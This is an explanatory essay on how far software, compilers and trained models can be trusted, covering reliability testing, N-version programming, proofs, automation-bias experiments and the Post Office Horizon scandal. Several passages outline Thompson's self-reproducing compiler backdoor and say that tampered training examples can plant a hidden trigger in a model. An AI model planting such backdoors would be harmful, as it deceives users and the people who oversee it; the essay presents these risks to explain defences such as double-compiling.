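When pn is 3, the chance of n correct bills in a row is about 5%. If p were higher than 3/n, the chance would be less than 5%, so a tester who sees such a run can say with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n. Even so, the chance that this program is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such programs usually are.

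The shopkeeper tried the program she bought on fifty old bills, and it got the right total every time. By this rule, she can rule out only a failure rate above about 6%. To rule out a failure rate above one wrong bill in 1,000, she would need 3,000 correct bills in a row.

For software that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours rather than bills. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli consider a target ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that only just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

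Testers can try to extrapolate a program's reliability from the bugs they have already fixed. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years.

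Slow systems are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli put the expected test time for the same target at 1.32 years. A billing program is slow in this sense, but the tester also has to know the right total for every test bill, and working out those totals may take far longer than running the program.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive in use. If all the test bills come from non-leap years, the program can pass three million of them without anyone finding the bug that makes it skip payments made on 29 February. A sample of old bills also cannot test how the program handles next year's tax rules.

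Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 still highly recommends statistical testing for validating the most critical systems, while recognising that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Testing may well be enough for a shop that can tolerate one wrong bill in 1,000.

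### Several programs instead of one

Engineers make hardware more reliable by installing three copies of a part and using the majority output. Three copies of one program would share every bug, so in the software equivalent, called N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions from the same specification.

Suppose that three versions fail independently, each once in 10,000 hours. The chance that at least two fail in the same hour is then about 3 × (1/10,000)², or three in 100 million. Testing one version to that standard would take 100 million hours, whereas testing all three to one failure in 10,000 hours takes only 30,000 hours in total.

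Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of the same program, part of a simple anti-missile system. The program read up to 100 simulated radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

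Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. The worst failed 9,656 times. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero at one of the points, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also shows that they do. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined first each appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. They suggest,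 among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

Even rare joint failures remove most of the reliability that voting among versions is expected to add. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. Voting still makes the system about ten times as reliable as one version, but anyone who assumed that the versions fail independently would overstate its reliability by a factor of more than 300. A year of testing would probably not expose the error, because a joint failure would happen only about once in eleven years.

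Knight and Leveson were careful not to claim that N-version programming never works. Their result concerned one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it.

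Two versions of a program are also useful without a vote. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed for too long. The crew could land safely without the system. This method works without determining which program is right, but it misses any mistake that both share.

The main practical objection to N-version programming used to be that N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started experimenting with producing many versions of a program from one specification. But if the same model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

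### Proof

A proof can cover every possible input, so it does not depend on how closely the tests resemble real use. The best-known example in this field is CompCert, a compiler that translates source code in the programming language C into an executable, the form a computer runs. Its developers proved that most of its steps preserve the meaning of the program.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault. Writing random programs that have a right answer was difficult, because Csmith had to avoid all 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard lists as having no defined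 meaning.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC turned a comparison of 1 with 255 into code that treated 1 as larger.

CompCert also had bugs, but in different places. Six wrong translations came from its front end, which reads the source code and which the proof did not yet cover. Two more bugs made it produce PowerPC instructions containing a number too big for its 16-bit field. The proof's description of the processor omitted that limit because the developers expected the assembler, the next program to run, to catch such errors, which it did. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle of the compiler, which optimises the code, after about six years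 of processor time, although they had found bugs there in all the other compilers. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end.

This is strong evidence that proof works on a realistic tool. The faults were in the parts the proof did not cover and in the proof's assumptions about the machine, which gives testers a good idea of where to look.

The study also qualifies the result from the 27 students. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a test. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs occur while the compiler is working on its internal version of the program, which differs a great deal between compilers. Separate programs may therefore fail more independently when they work in different ways.

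### What the specification leaves out

CompCert's oversized numbers came from a gap in a specification. A specification has to state both what the tool should do and what is assumed about the processor, the files the tool reads and the people who use it. A proof can succeed even if some of this is wrong.

Under the shopkeeper's specification, the program must add tax "at the current rate". If the rate changes on the 15th, this could mean the rate on the day of the sale or on the day of the bill. Writing the rule in a formal language would usefully force her to choose, but she could still choose the wrong date under the tax office's rules or forget to cover returned goods.

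The shopkeeper can narrow this gap, though a proof cannot close it. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues started with two independent specifications of the same system, compared them mathematically, and repaired the faults they found before anyone wrote the programs. If the shopkeeper and her bookkeeper each wrote a specification, they might well disagree about "current", and a comparison could expose the disagreement. But they might also both forget about returns, for the same reason that several students forgot about 180 degrees, and the comparison would then miss the omission.

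Trying things out can reveal what a specification omits. Knight and Leveson's specification was fairly unambiguous because an earlier experiment had used it and run into difficulties. Use by real customers can also reveal omissions, since a customer who has paid for a loaf she returned will complain whether or not the specification mentions returns.

### Thompson's compiler

Even if the shopkeeper had a perfect specification and a proof that her source code meets it, she would still have to rely on a compiler to turn that code correctly into the executable her computer runs.

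Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), explained how a compiler can contain something that its source code does not. His first example was harmless. The C compiler is written in C, so an older copy has to compile each new version. To add a symbol for the vertical tab character, a programmer first defines it as 11 in the source, then compiles the source and installs the result. The programmer can now replace the 11 with the symbol itself, because the installed compiler already translates that symbol as 11. From then on, the number is in the executable but not in the source.

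Thompson used the same trick to hide a way into other people's computers:

1. He altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code to accept a password known to him.
2. He added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both alterations into the new compiler.
3. He compiled the altered source, installed the result, and removed both alterations from the source.

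Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, and recompiling either would put the fault back. Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson used the compiler successfully against another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it.

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." An assembler or a processor's microcode could hide the same kind of fault, and it would be harder to find there. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. This agrees with the view that trust in a tool is really trust in its makers, but it makes the list of makers very long. The shopkeeper wrote her billing program herself, but she still depends on the people who built her compiler and the compiler used to compile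 it.

### Compiling twice

Henry Spencer sketched a reply to Thompson in 1998, and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked it out in detail. The user needs the suspect compiler, its supposed source code, and a second compiler that somebody else wrote. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the method has four steps:

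1. Compile the source with the suspect compiler and check that the result is identical to the suspect. This shows only that the process is repeatable, since Thompson's compiler would pass.
2. Compile the same source with the second compiler. The result will look different from the suspect, because the two compilers translate differently. But if the source is genuine, it should behave as the suspect is supposed to.
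3. Use this new compiler to compile the source once more. Since it should translate exactly as an honest copy of the suspect would, the output should now be the same as the suspect, bit for bit.
4. Compare the two. If they match, the suspect contains nothing that its source does not.

The suspect compiler is not used in steps 2 and 3, so it cannot insert anything. If the files differ, either someone has tampered with the suspect compiler or one of the method's assumptions is false.

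Those assumptions are fairly demanding. The second compiler, the computers involved and the program that compares the files must not contain a trick that affects this test. The second compiler must compile the source as intended, including any non-standard features of the language. The compiler that the source describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, and the settings must match those of the original build. Wheeler proved that the method works under such assumptions and applied it to four compilers, including GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

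The second compiler can be slow, and even malicious in ways that do not affect the test. If it was written before the suspect compiler existed, it is very unlikely to contain a trick aimed at that compiler.

The method also relies on two programs not sharing a fault, but Wheeler argues that Knight and Leveson's result does not undermine it. He says the 27 students made the same honest mistakes, whereas two teams are extremely unlikely to write the same self-copying sabotage by accident. He accepts that two compilers could share an ordinary bug, which the test would miss.

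A match also does not show that the source is harmless. Somebody still has to read it, but source code is much easier to read than an executable. Thompson's advice to trust people still applies, but in a weaker form, because the user no longer has to trust any one group of makers completely, as long as the groups have not all planted the same trick.

### Reproducible builds

Most people download executables instead of compiling software themselves, so published source code is little help if someone tampered with the program during compilation. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) aims to make every build of the same source identical, so that several independent parties can compile it and compare their results. Small details can make builds differ, such as a program recording the time it was compiled.

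In May 2026 Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian, a large distribution of free software, now blocks new packages from its next release if nobody can reproduce them. It also blocks updates that make an existing package irreproducible, though it will consider exceptions. Reproducible Builds runs the server that tries to rebuild the official packages. Sibaud's *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (2026) reported that, of the packages that do not depend on processor type, 23,371 were reproducible at the time and 414 were not.

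PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, is further behind. Cannon (2026) writes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that it has no defined way to make builds reproducible. Cannon thinks one is possible without extra work for the people who upload packages. It would require a record of the software used in each build, which would be useful by itself if any of that software later turned out to be compromised.

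Reproducible builds alone cannot detect the attack Thompson described. If everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, everyone gets the same corrupted program, and the copies match. But reproducible builds do provide the determinism that Wheeler's method needs.

### Trained models

Suppose the shop takes orders on handwritten slips and the shopkeeper buys a program to read them. The program is a trained model: its developers adjusted a large set of internal numbers until it gave good answers on many examples. Nobody could write a complete rule for telling a handwritten 1 from a 7, so there is no full specification against which to prove the program correct.

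Researchers can prove narrower claims about some models. For example, they may be able to show that no change below a certain size to the pixels of a given image will alter the model's answer. Such a proof would not help much here, because a slip handwritten by a new customer differs from earlier slips by much more than a small change to the pixels.

The 3/n rule uses only test results, so it applies to a model as it does to any other program. If the model reads 3,000 randomly chosen slips correctly, its error rate on slips like those is probably below one in 1,000. It is harder to know which other slips this estimate covers. The shopkeeper can list the kinds of bill her billing program will handle, though she may miss some, such as those affected by leap days, but she cannot list the features of handwriting that affect the model's accuracy. For a chatbot that accepts any question, it is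 not clear what a representative sample would be. If the supplier retrains the model, testing has to start again.

Thompson's problem is also worse for a model. Its training examples are the nearest thing it has to source code, and someone who tampers with a few of them may be able to plant a hidden trigger. A user who could repeat the training and get an identical model would know which examples it came from. But no one can review millions of examples the way a programmer reviews code, and each tampered example may look harmless on its own.

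Developers can sometimes avoid these difficulties by having a model write an ordinary program and then verifying the program. For example, Claude wrote con-leche, a proof checker for Lean. The accompanying proof is about con-leche, so users do not need a specification of Claude or a test of Claude's general reliability.

Reading handwriting cannot be fully specified for an ordinary program, so the shopkeeper cannot replace her model with one. She can, however, add an ordinary program that checks each of the model's readings against the price list and holds any unusually large quantity until she has looked at the slip. She could test that program or prove it correct by the usual methods. It would stop an order for four hundred loaves but miss a 1 misread as a 7.

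## How people and AI systems rely on tools in practice

The price-list check holds an odd order until the shopkeeper approves it, but she can press "approve" without reading the slip. After a few months in which every held order turned out to be correct, she may well do so. Psychologists have studied this kind of lapse for decades, mostly in pilots and people who supervise other machines.

### Too much reliance and too little

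In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people work with automation. They used "misuse" to mean relying on automation so much that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. "Disuse" meant neglecting automation that would have helped. They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without considering how this will affect the people who supervise the automation.

False alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers forget how rare the fault is. Suppose one bill in 1,000 is wrong, and a checking program flags 90% of wrong bills and 2% of correct ones. In a batch of 10,000, it flags nine of the ten wrong bills and about 200 correct ones, so only about 4% of its flags are real. A shopkeeper who has checked twenty flagged bills and found no errors will be tempted to ignore the rest, although a flagged bill is still about forty times as likely to be wrong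 as an average one.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), explain misuse and disuse partly by how well people's trust matches what a machine can do. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they count automation as an agent. Unlike Nguyen's unquestioning attitude, this trust comes in degrees, so a researcher can compare it with the machine's performance. Trust that matches the machine's capability is well calibrated, trust that exceeds it is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.

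Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how finely trust follows differences in capability. A shopkeeper's trust has poor resolution if she trusts a program that gets one bill in ten wrong almost as much as one that gets one in 1,000 wrong. Trust can also be specific to a function, as when she trusts the program's addition but not its tax table.

When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. But trust does not completely determine what people do, since an operator may trust a machine and still lack the time to switch it on.

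### The flight simulator experiment

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite other evidence.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both in an experiment they published in 1999. Skitka describes the method in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. This happened 100 times in all.

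Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes failed, but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
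| Missed, out of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses overall, out of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, but the aid still improved the group's overall score. Compared with students without it, they handled about eleven more events correctly where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. If an error caused by the aid were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the aid would do more harm than good. This figure is rough because the experimenters counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button.

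On average, the students thought the aid had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. By Lee and See's standard they trusted it too little, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions even though the correct readings were on the same screen. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. An accurate opinion of a tool's reliability therefore does not ensure that a person will check the gauges.

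Alberdi et al. warn that the term "over-reliance" may lead people to misunderstand such errors. A student who is busy with the joystick can reasonably take the aid's silence as evidence that nothing has happened, since it usually announces events. This is a fair defence of many omission errors but a weaker one for commission errors, because the instruction specifies which gauge to look at, and a glance at that gauge would show that the instruction is wrong.

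### Pilots and doctors

Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire during simulated flights. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

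Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were likely to "remember" signs that they expected but that had not been there. An investigator who asks users whether they checked a machine's warning may therefore get a sincere but false answer.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions affected the most experienced radiologists less, but still lowered their accuracy from 82% to 46%.

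Training people to use AI may not stop them from being misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the experimenters had put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73%, against 85% for the others. All the doctors had AI advice, so the trial does not show whether they would have done better without it.

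### Deciding what to hand over

People can also avoid a tool's errors by not giving it tasks where an error would be serious. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use the AI agent OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, such as finding a payment deadline and planning a schedule. When the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor, the students' trust was lowest, at 3.10 out of 5, and their wish for it to ask before acting was strongest, at 4.65. Checking an assignment before submission had higher stakes but did not cause the same reaction, perhaps because the students could verify the answer before anything left their computer. Some regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they rated the result a success.

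Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, recorded what people did instead of asking them. They gave 73 students sixteen tasks in a website's management system, and 50 of these students could use an AI assistant. The students did not use it significantly less for deleting things than for looking them up. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in use. The assistant reduced clicks and scrolling but did not save a significant amount of time.

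The two results are compatible. The students in the second study were deleting made-up posts, so a mistake had no consequences for them, whereas the email task in the first study at least resembled a situation where a mistake could be embarrassing. But the pilots who received the false fire warning also described a more careful policy than the one they had followed, so surveys of how people use tools probably make them look more cautious than they are.

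### Loss of skill

Someone who checks a tool's work needs to know what good work looks like, and may lose that knowledge by leaving the work to the tool. A shopkeeper who has added up bills for years can tell that £380 is too much for a small café's weekly bread. After five years of letting a program add them up, she may no longer be able to tell.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a loss among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they still did some without the AI. The study compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

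If the fall was real and the AI caused it, doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred when they worked without the tool. But nobody had randomly assigned the doctors to work with or without AI during those months. The centres were also busier afterwards, and tired doctors may find fewer adenomas. The size of the effect is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study covers only unassisted examinations, so it does not show that patients did worse overall.

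### The Post Office's Horizon system

In the experiments, the person who relied on the machine could check it by looking at another part of the screen. In the Horizon case, the British Post Office relied on the machine, and other people suffered when it was wrong.

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who run branches as self-employed contractors, recorded their sales, payments and cash movements in Horizon, which calculated how much money and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office generally demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster, and in many cases it treated the shortfall as evidence of a crime.

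Some of the shortfalls Horizon showed were of money that had never existed. In 2015 a worker at Dalmellington in Scotland was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash when the screen stopped responding properly. The worker pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so the branch seemed to be £24,000 short. A sub-postmaster in this position could only confirm the difference by recounting the cash. Finding the cause required records and technical knowledge that the Post Office and Fujitsu had.

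The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, for theft, fraud and false accounting. The Ministry of Justice accepts that courts convicted hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters. Dillon, in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at over 900. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters with support from the Post Office, and campaigners were still complaining in July 2026 about delays in reviewing those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

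In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament passed an act in 2024 that quashed the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once.

### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's recommendation, just as the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches, and the common-law presumption took its place.

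EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly, after which the other side has to prove that it was. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed is unlikely to be available without access to the system, so the presumption left the people least able to find the fault responsible for finding it.

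The rule change was probably not the only cause of the convictions. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or to disclose what it knew about the system's problems. Under the old rule, a witness from the Post Office or Fujitsu might still have testified that Horizon was working, and a court might have believed it, although the defence could at least have cross-examined the witness. Rules on the burden of proof work badly if one side can withhold the relevant records.

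Successive governments have defended the presumption on practical grounds. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Kidron says ministers from both main parties argued that almost all criminal cases now involve some computer evidence, so a change could cause delays and hinder prosecutors. This is a serious objection to making every prosecutor prove that every phone and till works, but a weaker one to a narrower rule. The government has favoured limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's calculated shortfalls, and leaving out evidence that a device merely records.

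Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for views in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore section 69 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew it after the minister suggested there might be another approach.

By the next debate, on 10 March, the plan was to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle criminal cases. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, complained that this left in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how defendants could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

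The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee writes those rules. Its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) has no item on computer evidence, though the members did discuss expert witnesses. They agreed that their rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption about computers is also common law, so new rules might make prosecutors disclose more about their software without removing the presumption, which appears to be still in force in late 2026. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* quotes another minister, Lord Stockwood, as saying that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

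A similar dispute has begun about Capture, an older program that branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the first Capture conviction was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing the appeal, although the government had agreed to pay compensation in such cases. The defendant has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the outcome.

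### Language models with a faulty calculator

AI systems also use tools. A language model that has to multiply two long numbers may send them to a calculator and copy the result into its answer. It then relies on the calculator much as the shopkeeper relies on her billing program.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, studied how language models respond when a calculator gives a wrong result without an error message. They altered its results by changing digits, shifting the size of the number or reversing its sign. The models often repeated the wrong result, even for sums they could do correctly without a calculator. They did better when they were warned in the prompt that the tool might be wrong.

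The models in that study are more than two years old, so its error rates can't be used to estimate those of current systems, but the difficulty it describes is more lasting. If a calculator returns 1,115,630 for 3,847 × 29, a model can notice that the answer should be a little under 4,000 × 30, or 120,000. If it returns 111,553 instead of 111,563, the size looks right. The model can find that error by redoing the calculation, but then it has little need for the calculator. With a search engine or a database, the model may have no independent way to produce the answer.

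Recent AI systems can be very good at finding faults in tools when asked. In 2026 they found several in the kernel of the proof assistant Lean, which mathematicians had relied on for years. But those systems were looking for bugs, and an agent booking a trip or preparing accounts may not be. Similarly, the students in the flight simulator could all read a gauge, but those with an aid missed far more of the unannounced events than those without one.

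### What helps

The obvious remedy for automation bias is to tell people to check. Skitka tested this and other remedies with 144 students on the same flight simulator. Some students worked alone, and others shared the monitoring with a co-pilot. Some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. The experimenters told one group that they could check the instructions, told another that they must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

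The co-pilot, the word "Verify" and the order to check made no significant difference to either kind of error. Teaching students about the errors helped a little. Students who were taught about them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those ordered to check and 3.84 for those with ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events as the others. This makes sense, because without an instruction, nothing prompts people to remember the lesson.

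Holding people accountable has had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues found that telling some pilots they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. They may already have been more careful people, in which case an employer could select for the trait but not create it by announcing a policy.

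There is better evidence for showing a tool's uncertainty at the right moment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a system that advised pilots on aircraft icing. Pilots who could see the system's confidence as it changed stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. The method requires a tool that can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Horizon could not have shown low confidence in a transfer it had wrongly recorded four times unless someone had written a check for duplicates.

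People may also need to see a tool fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some trainees experience an automated aid's mistakes during practice and only told others that it could make them. Those who had experienced the mistakes checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. The shopkeeper could do something similar by having someone slip a few wrong bills into each month's batch and tell her afterwards which ones she missed. Errors would then also be less rare, so she would have more reason to expect to find one when she checks.

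Forced checks can work if the user cannot complete them without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ordinary AI advice with designs that made people commit to their own answer first or wait before seeing the advice. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary advice or with explanations of the advice, but they liked these designs least.

The shopkeeper could apply this to her handwritten slips. When the price-list check holds an order, the screen could show her only the picture of the slip and a box for typing the quantity. The order would go through only if her figure matched the model's reading. Typing one number would take her a few seconds, but she could no longer approve an order for four hundred loaves by pressing a button. If she had to do this for every slip, she would be entering the orders by hand again.

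## Whether a tool can be kept from becoming an agent

The shopkeeper will probably get tired of approving held orders. She might let the software release any order close to a customer's usual quantity, then let it email customers about odd ones, and eventually tell it to keep the shelves stocked. The price-list check is plainly a tool, but the software after these changes seems much like an agent, and it is hard to say which change made the difference. The views on delegation all assume that people can tell tools from agents.

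### Two tests for agency

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a test based on prediction. An observer watches what a system receives and does, then compares two kinds of explanation. A device explanation gives a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "turn left at a wall". An agent explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever best serves it. If the observer initially thinks both equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

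P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent explanations, averaged over possible goals, gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device explanations.

Orseau, McGill and Legg tried this on an object moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the object moved in circles, the device explanation was far better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable. An object that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another counted as an agent only if the observer allowed for changes of goal, so the classification depends partly on the observer's assumptions.

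Kenton and colleagues instead ask whether the system would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is in the right-hand one. Ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, so it gets the cheese 70% of the time by stepping right. If the ice made the mouse slip three quarters of the time, a mouse that had learned this would step left. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it wants the cheese and not the square.

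The two tests give these results for some familiar systems:

| System | Does a goal predict it better than a rule? (Orseau and colleagues) | Would it adapt by itself? (Kenton and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | about equal | no |
| Billing program | no | no |
| Chess program that searches | yes | yes, once it has the new rules |
| Chess network without search | yes | no |
| Route planner | yes | yes, once it has the new map |

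"Turn on the heater when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of a thermostat. But if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass the second test.

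The rule describes the billing program more briefly than a goal would, because explaining the goal of "correct totals" would require spelling out the same arithmetic. The program would also print the same totals if customers began paying only half of each bill.

The tests give different results for a trained network that picks a chess move in one step. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar network for Go. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. But if a tournament counted stalemate as a win, the chess network would play as before until somebody retrained it, whereas a program that searches through possible continuations would change its play as soon as it had the new rule. Kenton and colleagues therefore generally count the training process as an agent but not the finished network.

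Their test depends on a distinction between informing a system and rebuilding it. Updating a planner's map seems like informing it, and rewiring a thermostat seems like rebuilding it, but both change the machine. Language models make the distinction even harder to draw. Their internal numbers normally stay fixed after training, yet a sentence in the prompt can inform a model that a command now does something else, and the model may then choose a different command.

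Kenton and colleagues object that the prediction test looks only at what a system actually does, so it may mistake a rock that happens to block a pipe for an agent. A defender of the prediction test could reply that "it stays where it is" describes the rock more simply than any goal does. Kenton and colleagues' own test is also relative, since what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. Both tests classify the route planner as an agent, though most people would call it a tool.

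### Software that only advises

The best-known proposal for keeping powerful AI a tool comes from Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, was then studying how to give a very powerful AI agent safe goals. Karnofsky objected that it was neglecting the option of building a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore.

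On Karnofsky's account, agents and tools both first use their data to calculate which action would maximise some parameter. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose which to build. Karnofsky accepts that one could attribute a goal to Google Maps based on its behaviour, as the two tests do, but he sees no reason for it to trick its user, because no part of it is designed to make the user drive the route.

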